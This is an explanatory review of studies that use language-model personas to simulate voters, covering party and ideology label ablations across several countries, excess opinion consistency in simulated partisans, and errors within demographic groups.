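Zhang and colleagues also tried random traits in place of the fitted mix. In the battleground states, the typical error rose from 3–5 points to 32–39. The random version changed all the traits, so the increase can't be attributed to party and ideology alone. The size of the error is also strange, because if votes follow party, a random mix of Democrats and Republicans should split roughly evenly, which would be nearly right in a battleground state. Something else must have pushed the votes so far to one side.

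Kang calibrated ideology for South Korea and reports an average error of 7.1 points with the full method, compared with 36.8 points with the plain prompt. But the full method also included telling the model which parties conservatives and progressives like, and that moderates are about equally likely to vote for either side, so calibration may have contributed little to the improvement.

The Korean data also show that "known" shares can depend on which answers a survey allows. One survey without a "don't know" option finds about 33 percent moderates. Gallup Korea, which allows that answer, finds 48 percent if "don't know" counts as moderate.

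Adjusting the first survey's ideological mix to match Gallup's seems to have distorted the mix within regions. In Jeolla, the progressive stronghold, the survey had 56 percent progressives and 16 percent conservatives, while the calibrated personas were 36 percent progressive and 14 percent conservative. That would help explain why the simulation gave progressives too few votes there. In all four regions for which Kang gives figures, the progressive share is further below its survey level than the conservative share is. This could account for some of the conservative surplus in the parliamentary elections, but it doesn't explain all of the errors, since the same method overestimated progressives in two presidential elections.

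#### Traits from published research

Researchers can also set a persona's traits in advance instead of correcting what a model has invented. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) draws stable traits from a fixed distribution and uses model-written backstories as a baseline. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases the traits on more than 11,000 studies of human subjects. For each task, it finds relevant studies, selects a few traits that link demographics to the outcome, and samples each persona's values from the relationships those studies report.

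Ye and colleagues compared these personas with three others: demographics only, demographics plus traits guessed by the model, and a model-written life story. The new method did well at simulating opinions of AI tools and belief in fake headlines. On attitudes to income redistribution, the most political of the three tasks, the results were mixed, and some of the simpler personas did better. The sampled traits also depended partly on the model, because most abstracts give only the direction of a relationship and GPT-5.2 was used to estimate its strength.

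## Removing ideology and party labels, in the United States and elsewhere

Respondents' own party and ideology labels add information about the voter, unlike labels that a model generates. To measure how much they add, researchers run an ablation, in which they delete the label, rerun the simulation and compare the results. In the United States, party and ideology are enough to predict most votes. Models did much worse in Chile, Germany and European Parliament elections, even with political labels in the persona.

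### One label at a time

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ElectionSim*, ran an early ablation of this kind. They drew 1,000 respondents at random from the 2020 ANES and had GPT-4o-mini answer 49 survey questions as each of them. Six of the questions were closely tied to voting. The full personas listed twelve traits, including party and ideology, and the prompt included the date. The researchers then removed one item at a time. These are the scores, in percent:

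| Persona | All questions, Micro-F1 | All questions, Macro-F1 | Voting questions, Micro-F1 | Voting questions, Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 75.39 | 58.18 | 80.26 | 74.72 |
| Without the date | 75.31 | 57.26 | 80.68 | 79.17 |
| Without ideology | 74.18 | 53.48 | 79.70 | 72.43 |
| Without party | 73.48 | 54.23 | 74.67 | 68.63 |

Each question takes one answer, so Micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of the model's answers that match the respondents'. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each answer option, with every option weighted equally however few people chose it. An option's score combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that option that were correct) with recall (the share of people choosing that option whose answer the model predicted correctly). If 90 of 100 people support a policy and the other 10 oppose it, a model that predicts "support"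 for everyone has a Micro-F1 of 90 percent but a Macro-F1 of only 47 percent, because it scores zero on "oppose".

Removing party lowered accuracy on the voting questions by 5.6 points. Removing ideology lowered it by 0.6 points, which is about 34 answers in 6,000 and could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ideology matters more than party across all questions. That is true only of Macro-F1, which fell by 4.7 points without ideology and by 4.0 without party. Accuracy fell more without party (1.9 points) than without ideology (1.2). Macro-F1 is also unreliable for comparing such small differences, since rewriting the same traits as a short autobiography lowered it by 3.9 points over all questions and raised it by 6.1 on the voting questions.

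The 0.6 points understate the value of an ideology label, because party was still in the persona. Labeling a persona conservative adds little information when it is already labeled Republican. Zhang and colleagues only tested removing the label. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, uses a better design, which adds each group of traits to a bare profile and also removes it from a full one. The two results bracket the group's contribution, as long as that contribution only rises or only falls as other traits are added.

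None of their four scores would reveal a partisan skew, which can only be seen in vote totals. Zhang and colleagues report these totals for six states in 2020, simulated with personas that included both party and ideology. GPT-4o-mini overstated Biden's share in five of the six. The average error over all six was 3.2 points in his favour, and the largest was 7.9 points, in West Virginia. A skew can evidently remain when personas include both labels, but a classifier had inferred these labels from people's social-media posts, and its mistakes may be part of the cause.

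### The same ablation in Chile and the United States

Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025), in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, removed the labels both singly and together, in two countries. They simulated the 2020 US presidential election and the 2021 presidential runoff in Chile. The American personas came from 660 ANES respondents who remained after data cleaning, and the Chilean ones from a national survey in late 2022, for which the researchers give no sample size. The prompts were in English, contained five worked examples and asked the model to reason before answering. These are the percentages of votes that their best model, Llama-13B, predicted correctly:

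| Persona | United States | Chile | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All variables | 88 | 69 | 19 |
| Political variables only | 87 | 59 | 28 |
| No political variables | 61 | 54 | 7 |
| All except ideology | 83 | 53 | 30 |
| All except party | 85 | 67 | 18 |

The political variables (ideology, party and interest in politics) did almost as well on their own as the full persona in the United States, but not in Chile. Without them, most of the gap between the countries disappeared.

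The American column shows how much party and ideology overlap. Removing ideology lowered the score by 5 points, removing party by 3 and removing political interest by 1, but removing all three lowered it by 27. Either label can largely replace the other, so removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. Li and colleagues removed the political features together in their GPT-4o run for 2016, which is one reason its error was so much larger than any in the *ElectionSim* ablation.

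In a simulation of Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum, no other variable made up for the loss of ideology. Removing it lowered accuracy from 63 to 47 percent, slightly more than removing all the political variables did. Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to Chile being a less politicised society, where models depend less on political variables. Their figures don't fit this well, because ideology was the most valuable single item in the Chilean personas. Unlike in the United States, though, ideology wasn't enough by itself. The model also needed other traits, such as religion, whose removal lowered accuracy by 6 points in Chile and 2 in the United States.

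The small gap without political variables is also weak evidence that Llama-13B predicts votes from demographics equally well in both countries. About 59 percent of the two-party voters in the 2020 ANES chose Biden, and Gabriel Boric won the Chilean runoff with about 56 percent. If the two samples voted in similar proportions, predicting the winner for everyone would have scored about 59 percent in the United States and 56 percent in Chile. Llama-13B scored 61 and 54 percent, so the gap shrank because the model did only about as well as that in each country.

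#### What the data could support

Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the gap between the two countries to the language model, not to Chileans being harder to predict. They trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on the same variables, and it correctly predicted 92 percent of American votes and 90 percent of Chilean ones. They treat these nearly equal figures as the ceiling on accuracy in each country.

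That is probably right, but the ceiling is too high. The researchers trained the random forest on the same people whose votes it then predicted. A flexible method can partly memorise its training sample, including patterns that don't hold for other people. The true limit in Chile could be well below 90 percent. Training on half of the respondents and predicting the other half would give a fairer figure.

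Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, raised the accuracy of the Chilean simulation only from 69 to 71 percent and made the distribution of votes worse. Jensen–Shannon similarity, which compares simulated and real distributions within social groups and equals 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The weak result isn't surprising, because the training examples came from other rounds of the Chilean survey and deliberately excluded the votes that the model had to predict. The model could learn more about Chileans' opinions, but it saw no examples of how left-wing or right-wing Chileans had voted in the runoff.

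The number of parties can't explain the 19-point gap here, because the Chilean runoff had only two candidates and the American contest effectively had two as well. It could help explain why simulations of American votes did better than German ones in *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models*.

### Germany: the right side, the wrong party

An ideology label has a more basic limitation in a multi-party system, where several parties share each side of the spectrum. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) simulated the 2017 German election with GPT-3.5, using personas based on 1,905 survey respondents. The personas included left–right position, party identification and its strength, and views on immigration and income inequality. The researchers prompted the model in German and collected five answers for each persona.

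Only 46 percent of the predictions matched the respondent's reported choice, counting not voting as a choice. The simulation overestimated the number of non-voters and the votes for the Greens and the Left party, and underestimated the votes for the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD. Its estimates for the two largest parties, the centre-right CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD, were about right.

The researchers also fitted a regression to the real votes, using the same variables, and it scored 62 percent. The table compares the two by party using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how many of a party's voters also identify with it, calculated from the survey's cross-tabulation of party identification and vote.

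| Party | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression | Voters who identify with the party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDU/CSU | 0.62 | 0.73 | 76% |
| SPD | 0.52 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Greens | 0.52 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Left | 0.45 | 0.64 | 59% |
| FDP | 0.34 | 0.50 | 38% |
| AfD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 41% |

GPT-3.5 did worst on the two parties that drew most of their votes from people who didn't identify with them. von der Heyde and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on party identification and does poorly without it. The regression identified AfD voters much more reliably, so the personas contained other evidence about them that GPT-3.5 failed to use. For example, wanting to limit immigration made a real respondent less likely to vote Green and more likely to vote AfD. In the simulation, it lowered the chance of a Green vote but didn't raise the chance of an AfD vote.

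GPT-3.5 did not even use party identification well. A rule that predicts every respondent will choose the party they identify with, and counts everyone without a party as an error, gets about 55 percent of the choices right by the survey's figures. That is 9 points more than GPT-3.5. The model must often have failed to choose a persona's stated party when the real voter chose it. The researchers made its answers fairly random to imitate the variation in human responses, which may have caused some of these errors.

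A left–right label alone would be far less useful in Germany than in the United States, because each side in Germany has several parties. If each side had only one party, a perfectly accurate label would be enough to predict every vote. Among the survey's voters for Germany's six main parties, 54 percent chose the CDU/CSU, FDP or AfD and 46 percent chose the SPD, Greens or Left. A model given each voter's correct side that always picked the largest party on that side would get 53 percent of the votes right. It would predict 54 percent for the CDU/CSU, 46 percent for the SPD and nothing for the other four parties.

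Voting advice from a newer model has the same weakness. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended parties to German survey respondents. It usually chose a party from the same ideological bloc as an expert model did, but not the same party. It recommended the AfD to 29 percent of respondents, although just under 15 percent had voted for it, and the Left to fewer than 2 percent. GPT-3.5's simulation had instead underestimated the AfD's vote and overestimated the Left's. Recommending a party is a different task from predicting a vote, so this isn't a reversal of the skew, but in both cases a respondent's left–right position isn't enough to determine the party.

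### The 2024 European elections

The European Parliament elections allow a comparison across 27 countries. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to predict the 2024 vote before it took place. They based the personas on 26,047 respondents to a survey conducted a year earlier. Each persona included six demographic traits and four attitudes (interest in politics, left–right position, trust in the European Union and opinion on European integration), but not party identification. The prompt listed the main parties in the persona's country.

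von der Heyde (2025), in a talk also titled *United in Diversity?*, reports that the full English prompt picked the largest party correctly in 11 of 27 countries. The average error in a party's vote share was between 7 and 15 points. The model also predicted turnout of 83 percent, when the actual average was 49 percent, so many people who stayed at home contributed to the simulated result.

Removing the four attitudes made the predictions even worse in every prompt language. As in the American ablations, political information helped, but it didn't bring the predicted totals close to the true ones. The experiment removed the attitudes together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from left–right position.

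Errors were larger in Eastern Europe and in countries with Slavic languages. A plausible reason is that the models were trained on less text about these countries, though their party systems also change quickly. Even in Germany, the list included the BSW, which was founded only in January 2024, so GPT-4-Turbo's training data probably contained very little about it. An ideology label can't help a model match voters to a party whose positions it hasn't learned. Llama 3.1 had similar problems, so they weren't specific to OpenAI's model.

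Some of the error must come from the survey. Respondents answered a year before the election, and people's attitudes may have changed since. The benchmark was the official result, not the respondents' own votes. A regression fitted to the previous European election would have shown how accurate a forecast from this survey could be.

The errors were also larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. Together with the surplus of Green and Left votes in the German simulation, this suggests a leftward skew that ideology labels did not remove. Such a skew would be consistent with *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), which found that models voting without a detailed persona favoured the left in both European and American elections.

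Richer personas may also have little effect when a model responds mostly to the name of the country. Wang tested two small models on 42 questions, most of them about attitudes, in 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to age, gender and birth year raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding further details, including left–right position, did not consistently improve the results, and the models captured almost none of the differences between individuals. However, no persona included a party, and many of the questions were about topics such as health and social trust, which a political label would probably not predict well.

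### A Czech total without political labels

The simulation of the 2021 Czech election by Neruda and colleagues seems to show that ideology and party labels aren't needed. Its 3,880 personas had ten variables: gender, age, education, region, district, size of municipality, employment, household income, living standard and interest in politics. None of these gives ideology or party, yet the average error per party was only about 2.5 points for the best models.

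That average makes a multi-party simulation look more accurate than it is. It covers nine categories (eight parties or alliances and "other"), so the absolute errors add up to about 22.5 points. Each misplaced vote counts twice in that total, once for the category that gains it and once for the category that loses it, so about 11 percent of the vote ended up in the wrong category. In a two-party contest, an average error of 2.5 points would misplace only 2.5 percent. By share of misplaced votes, the Czech simulation was about as inaccurate as GPT-4o's 2020 ANES simulation with the demographic prompt, which was 11 points off.

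Neruda and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors were about as large as those of pre-election polls. But the polls dated from late summer, too early to capture a shift between two opposition alliances. An analysis they cite found that about 370,000 voters moved from PirSTAN to SPOLU in the last phase of the campaign. The models also had the advantage of training text from after the election.

The simulation did reproduce the structure of Czech politics. Across personas, GPT-4o's predicted probabilities of voting for SPOLU and PirSTAN were positively correlated (0.76), while those for PirSTAN and ANO, the then prime minister's party, were negatively correlated (−0.81). So the model could use demographics to place people on one side or the other. Choosing between parties on the same side is harder, as in Germany. Support for ANO is particularly hard to predict, because political cynicism predicts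 it better than demographics do.

The survey also asked about NATO and the war in Ukraine, but the researchers deliberately left these answers out. Adding them would be an easy way to test whether political information improves the Czech totals, which the existing runs cannot show.

### When a label can help

For an ideology label to improve a simulation, ideology has to predict the vote in that country, and the model has to know how. Comparing the model with a statistical benchmark fitted to real votes helps to tell the two requirements apart. These are the percentages of votes predicted correctly from the full personas:

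| Simulation | Language model | Benchmark | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2020 | 88 | 92 | 4 |
| Chile, 2021 | 69 | 90 | 21 |
| Germany, 2017 | 46 | 62 | 16 |

The United States meets both requirements. In Chile the main problem seems to be the model's knowledge, although the inflated ceiling makes that problem look larger than it is. Germany meets neither requirement. Even a regression using party, ideology and opinions gets more than a third of the choices wrong, and GPT-3.5 was much less accurate than the regression. The benchmarks use different methods, so only large differences between the rows are informative. To isolate the effect of the ideology label, researchers would also need to run both the model and the benchmark without it, which none of these studies did.

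The models in the table date from 2022 and 2023. Newer models probably contain more information about Chilean and German parties, which would narrow the gaps, but it can't make up for information missing from the personas.

A researcher can also add information that the model lacks to the prompt, as Kang did for South Korea by describing how each ideological group tends to vote. This makes the ideology label usable even if the model has little information about the country. But the simulated vote then depends heavily on the researcher's description, which may be accurate for one election and wrong for the next.

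## How party and ideology labels make simulated voters too consistent

Party and ideology labels account for much of the accuracy of American vote simulations, but they also make simulated partisans too predictable. In an early example, *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 vote in the 2020 election as 5,441 invented people. They drew each of eight traits, including party and ideology, separately from its distribution in ANES, so they didn't need individual records. This must have produced some unlikely combinations, such as strong Democrats who were extremely conservative. Over ten runs, Biden's share averaged 57.4 percent, within 1.5 points of his share among the real respondents.

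When Sun and colleagues simulated each party's supporters separately, 99.96 percent of the simulated Democrats voted for Biden and 99.22 percent of the simulated Republicans voted for Trump. This helps explain why drawing the traits independently reduced the accuracy of the vote total so little. If votes depend almost entirely on party, the total depends on how many people are in each party and hardly at all on which of them are also religious or conservative.

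The simulated parties were also too far apart on issues. Among real respondents, 86 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans supported same-sex marriage, a gap of 35 points. In the simulation, the figures were 99.9 and 40 percent, a gap of 60 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training to avoid harmful answers made it favour tolerant ones. That might explain the simulated Democrats' answers, but it can't explain why simulated Republicans were less supportive than real ones.

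### How loosely people's opinions fit together

Political scientists have long known that most people are less consistent than this. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the word "constraint" for how well we can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. He compared candidates for Congress with a cross-section of the public in 1958, using a correlation coefficient that is 0 for unrelated opinions and 1 for perfectly matched ones:

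| Average correlation | Candidates | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Views on federal housing predicted views on foreign aid fairly well among candidates but very poorly among ordinary voters. In interviews from 1956, only about 2.5 percent of the public actively relied on an abstract scale, such as liberal to conservative, to judge parties and candidates.

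Low correlations don't prove that people's opinions are disorganised, because each person might have a coherent outlook that differs from everyone else's. Converse tested this by asking the same people the same questions again, usually about two years later. On a typical issue, only 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He concluded that many people had no real opinion.

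Answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people never change their minds and everyone else answers at random. If s is the share with fixed opinions, the model predicts that s + (1 − s)/2 of people will take the same side twice. If the model also held for the typical issue, where 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, only 30 percent would have fixed opinions. The other issues fitted less well, though, and later researchers attributed part of the instability in people's answers to imprecise survey questions.

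Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2023), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, found that a nontrivial share of people whose preferences were ideologically inconsistent knew it. When the researchers brought up ideological norms before asking about policy, people's answers followed ideology more closely. A persona prompt may have a similar effect on a model, since it states the person's ideology just before every question.

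### Measuring the excess

Americans' opinions have become more closely linked since the 1950s, so a fair test needs recent respondents. Bang, Kim and Min ran such a test in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, using three American surveys. In one, 622 online workers were asked 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most were asked again ten days later. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey on federal spending. Each persona included the respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

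To illustrate what they measured, suppose we ask a public that is half Democrats and half Republicans about a carbon tax and stricter bank rules. Suppose also that within each party, a person's view on one policy is unrelated to their view on the other.

| | Real public | Simulated public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats in favour of each policy | 65% | 80% |
| Republicans in favour of each policy | 35% | 20% |
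| Total in favour of each policy | 50% | 50% |
| Variation explained by party | 9% | 36% |
| Correlation between the two issues | 0.09 | 0.36 |

When the two parties are equal in size and opinion is evenly divided, the share of the differences between people that party explains is the square of the gap between the parties. Doubling the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore quadruples that share, from 0.09 to 0.36. The correlation between the issues rises by the same factor, because party is the only thing that links them here. The totals don't change, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

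These are the results for the 14-question survey, which all three models answered. A value of 1 would match the human sample.

| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

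In all three surveys, simulated voters' unrelated opinions were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Two human samples differed by at most about 20 percent on any of these measures, so sampling error can't explain gaps this large. They also fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o's simulated votes follow ideology far more closely than real votes do.

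GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model and the most advanced of the three, was the most extreme on every measure. This is evidence that better models won't fix the problem by themselves. However, GPT-6.1 Sol gave all 14 answers for a persona in one reply, which may have made them more consistent. The other two models are also much smaller, and the comparison covers only one survey.

### Noise instead of disagreement

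Researchers have tried several ways to make simulated voters less consistent. They can raise the temperature (a setting that makes a model's answers more random), add an instruction saying that real people often hold mixed views, or give each persona a backstory. All of these can lower the correlations between answers, but correlations also fall when people answer carelessly, so a lower correlation doesn't by itself show that the simulation is more realistic.

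Suppose each persona in the example's simulated public has fixed opinions but replaces half of its answers with coin flips. Support falls to 65 percent among Democrats and rises to 35 percent among Republicans, and the correlation between the issues drops to 0.09. Every figure in the table now matches the real public, but a persona asked the same question twice gives the same answer only 62.5 percent of the time.

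Test-retest reliability detects this. It is the correlation between two independent answers from the same persona to the same question, and it can be written as

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within a persona).

The first variance measures how much the personas' average answers differ from one another, and the second how much a single persona's answers vary when it answers repeatedly. Bang and colleagues divided the result by the reliability of real respondents. Here are their main results for Qwen on the 14-question survey, after they had adjusted every simulation to match the real answers within each party:

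| Persona | Correlation error | Reliability (people = 1) | Correlation between unrelated issues (people = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Plain persona | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Diversity instruction | 1.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Plain persona, forced to be consistent | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
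| Latent-predisposition persona | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

The life story looks best on correlations alone. But real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1 percent of cases over ten days, while Qwen's personas switched in 14.9 to 18.1 percent with the usual remedies. A researcher using these personas to study opinion change would find about twice as much change as really occurred, with no event to cause it. When Bang and colleagues forced the personas to answer consistently, the excess correlations came back.

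The noise explanation fits Qwen best. Gemma's plain personas were already about as consistent as people, and most of the remedies did not change that. The diversity instruction reduced Gemma's correlation error from 2.64 to 2.20 while keeping 90 percent of human reliability, which looks like a small but real improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were at least as reliable as people's with every kind of persona.

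These differences also make the models harder to compare. Noise weakens measured correlations, so Qwen may look less partisan than Gemma partly because its answers are less stable.

### Giving each persona its own disagreements

The method that Bang and colleagues propose, latent-predisposition personas, replaces random answers with fixed differences between people. It begins with the plain persona and adds three kinds of information, all drawn at random:

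1. Political engagement is high for 25 percent of personas, medium for 35 percent and low for 40 percent.
2. Six values, such as tradition, security and personal achievement, are each "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the person.
3. For each issue, the persona states whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than most people who share their general politics.

The third draw depends on the first, following Converse's idea that engaged people have more consistent views. For each issue, the program draws a number z from a standard normal distribution and compares its absolute value with two thresholds, 0.4k and 1.2k. The person does not deviate if the value is below the first threshold, is "somewhat" different if it is between the two, and is "noticeably" different if it is above the second. k is 0.6 for low engagement and 1.6 for medium engagement. Highly engaged people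 never deviate.

Suppose the random draw z is 1.0. For a person with low engagement, the thresholds are 0.24 and 0.72. The draw exceeds both, so the person differs noticeably from their political side. For a person with medium engagement, the thresholds are 0.64 and 1.92. The draw exceeds only the first, so the person differs only somewhat. Overall, people with low engagement match their side on 19 percent of issues, compared with 48 percent for people with medium engagement.

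One resulting persona is a strong Democrat in his thirties who calls himself liberal and rarely follows politics. He is noticeably more liberal than his political side on bank regulation, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and somewhat more conservative on climate. Because these statements stay in the prompt, he should disagree with other Democrats in the same way each time.

#### Sharpening and calibration

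The program then reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer and sharpens these probabilities to make the persona more decisive. It raises each one to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model assigns 60 percent to one answer and 40 percent to the other, sharpening raises the first to about 94 percent.

Finally, calibration adjusts the answers to match real survey totals, either overall or within each party. Suppose 70 percent of simulated answers support a policy but only 55 percent of real ones do. The program multiplies each persona's probability of support by 55/70 and adds the difference to "oppose". A persona with a 90 percent chance of supporting the policy drops to 71 percent, and one with a 20 percent chance drops to 16 percent, so their order stays the same.

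This calibration step restores some randomness, since a persona that was certain to support the policy now does so only 79 percent of the time. It also requires real survey results on each question. To calibrate the vote itself, a researcher would need the result that the simulation was meant to predict.

### What the method gained

On Qwen, the new personas had nearly human reliability and almost the right correlation between unrelated issues. The correlation error is the square root of the summed squared differences in correlation over all 91 pairs of questions, so dividing it by √91 gives a typical error per pair. This was 0.18 for the new personas, 0.27 for the plain personas forced to be consistent, and 0.12 for two samples of people.

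Bang and colleagues also compared the methods at 90 percent of human reliability, so that no method could score better by answering more randomly. Latent-predisposition personas had the lowest correlation error for both Qwen and Gemma on all three surveys. Their advantage was clear on two surveys but small on the third, which was about federal spending. On that survey, Gemma's error was 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative.

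Most of this gain came from the issue-by-issue deviations. Removing them raised the correlation error from 1.68 to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead of the three political ingredients gave errors of 2.10 and 2.51, so the benefit doesn't come from a longer prompt. The values improved results on Qwen but slightly worsened them on Gemma.

Linking deviations to engagement, the part closest to Converse's work, slightly increased the error on the 14-question survey but improved results on some of the other surveys. The human evidence for this link is also mixed. In the ten-day retest, independents and weak partisans answered at least as consistently as strong partisans. This is inconclusive because the surveys didn't measure political interest directly, and party strength is a poor substitute. Converse found more independents than strong partisans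 among the most politically sophisticated people.

Bang and colleagues tried a more precise ideology label, giving each persona one continuous score drawn around its party's average, but it did not solve the problem. At 90 percent of human reliability, Qwen's error was 2.30 with this score and 1.65 with the full method. Because a single score only makes a Democrat more or less conservative overall, it can't represent one who is conservative on taxes and liberal on banks.

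#### What remained wrong

The deviations only affect issues named in the persona. When Bang and colleagues stated deviations on three of the five issues, opinions on the other two were as closely tied to the rest as with plain personas. A persona with independent views on taxes and climate might therefore still vote exactly as its party label suggests, though the study didn't simulate an election to test this.

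GPT-6.1 Sol applied the deviations too literally. If a persona was more conservative on climate, the model made it more conservative on every climate question, so correlations within an issue rose to about twice the human level. After calibration within each party, its correlation error was 2.22, worse than the 1.91 with a simple diversity instruction. Gemma's personas switched sides too rarely, in 0.4 percent of cases compared with 8.1 percent for people.

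Simulated people also reacted too strongly to news. In an experiment on support for federal spending, a news story about an issue shifted real people's support for spending on it by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. For Qwen, the shift was 0.64 with plain personas and 0.39 to 0.48 with the new ones, still about four to five times the effect on real people.

The method is also not meant to predict individuals. The program draws the deviations without using the respondent's answers, so a Democrat who dislikes taxes in the simulation may actually favor them. As with randomly assigned ideology labels, the simulated public can become more realistic while individual predictions get worse.

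Interviews can supply real differences between voters instead of invented ones. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work that simulated 1,052 Americans and scored each simulation against how consistently the real person answered the same questions twice. Simulations built from interviews came close to that standard, and those given only demographics did worse. But interviewing everyone loses much of the savings from simulating them.

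### Removing political identity in layers

Another approach is to remove political statements from the persona. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) does this with personas based on the 2020 ANES. The full version listed the political figures and groups the person loved or hated, their party identification and their 2020 vote. The researchers removed these three layers in that order, but kept ideology, demographics and the issues the person thought most important.

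The love and hate statements came from questions that ask people to rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 or below became "You hate", and 90 or above became "You love". Each persona then answered questions about the parties, and up to 500 personas used a simulated social network similar to Twitter. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, and three other models gave similar results.

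With the full persona, the gap between simulated voters' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than in ANES. Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap down to the ANES level, and removing more of the persona made it too small.

Other measures depended on different parts of the persona. With full personas, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same about Democrats. Removing the love and hate statements barely changed these judgements, which softened only when party identification was also removed.

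The same was true of the social network, where almost nobody with a full persona followed anyone from the other party. Removing party identification as well as the love and hate statements produced the largest increase in cross-party ties. This brought Republicans close to the 21.5 percent rate among state legislators on Twitter. Democrats reached that rate only after their past vote was also removed from the persona, and by then their ratings of the two parties were too close together.

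No version of the persona matched all the real-world comparisons, so a researcher who tuned it to match one would have got another wrong. The Twitter comparisons are rough, since legislators and people who follow politicians are not typical users. The ratings have a much better benchmark, because it comes from the same respondents the personas were based on.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, meaning how much a statement stands out. A survey asks for a position on every topic, even those the person rarely thinks about. Once that position is in a prompt, it can influence everything the model does as that person. To test whether other interests would weaken the effect of politics, the researchers gave half of the personas a love of soccer and the other half a hatred of it. This didn't change political polarisation. As the researchers removed political statements,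 the personas divided more by their feelings about soccer, though never as strongly as by politics.

Telling a model that someone cares little about politics may not help much either. Michailidis and colleagues warn that even "You never talk about politics" can make politics more prominent. Bang and colleagues partly tested this with personas that stated a person's engagement and values but not the issues on which they disagreed with their own side. With the same sharpening, Qwen's correlation between unrelated issues was 1.44 times the human level for these personas, compared with 1.63 for plain personas and 1.10 for personas that also stated those disagreements.

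## Errors within social groups, and attempts to correct them

A simulation can exaggerate the differences between men and women, or between people with more and less education, and still produce an accurate total. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured these errors in each group and tried several ways to correct them. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, and Llama 3.1 8B to simulate the votes of ANES respondents. They included every respondent who had complete records and reported voting for one of the two main candidates, which gave 3,793 people for 2012, 1,978 for 2016 and 5,141 for 2020.

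Each persona included race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party identification. Respondents reported their own ideology, so any error in the results remained despite genuine ideology labels.

### Large group errors behind small total errors

The error for a group is its simulated Republican share minus the Republican share its members reported. Qi and colleagues use Democratic shares, which gives errors of the same size with the opposite sign. The error in the total is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size, so errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do between states.

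In 2016, Claude's Republican share was 9.4 points too high among men and 8.6 points too low among women, and its total was off by 0.1 points. These are the errors in points, where a plus sign means too many Republican votes:

| | Claude 2012 | Claude 2016 | Claude 2020 | Llama 2012 | Llama 2016 | Llama 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | +8.5 | +9.4 | +10.6 | +12.0 | +13.7 | +2.7 |
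| High school or less | +4.7 | +7.6 | +10.8 | +11.0 | +16.2 | +6.3 |
| All respondents | +2.6 | ±0.1 | +3.1 | +8.3 | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Votes predicted correctly | 82.3% | 83.1% | 84.8% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 85.8% |

The errors for all respondents come from single runs, while those in the other rows combine five runs. In 2020, both models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly and came within about 3 points of the overall result, but Claude's errors for men and for the least educated voters still exceeded 10 points.

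Claude's simulated gender gap was about three times as large as the real one over the three elections, and Llama's was 2.3 to 3 times as large. In 2020, Claude's simulated men and women were about 20 points apart, compared with 5 or 6 points among the respondents.

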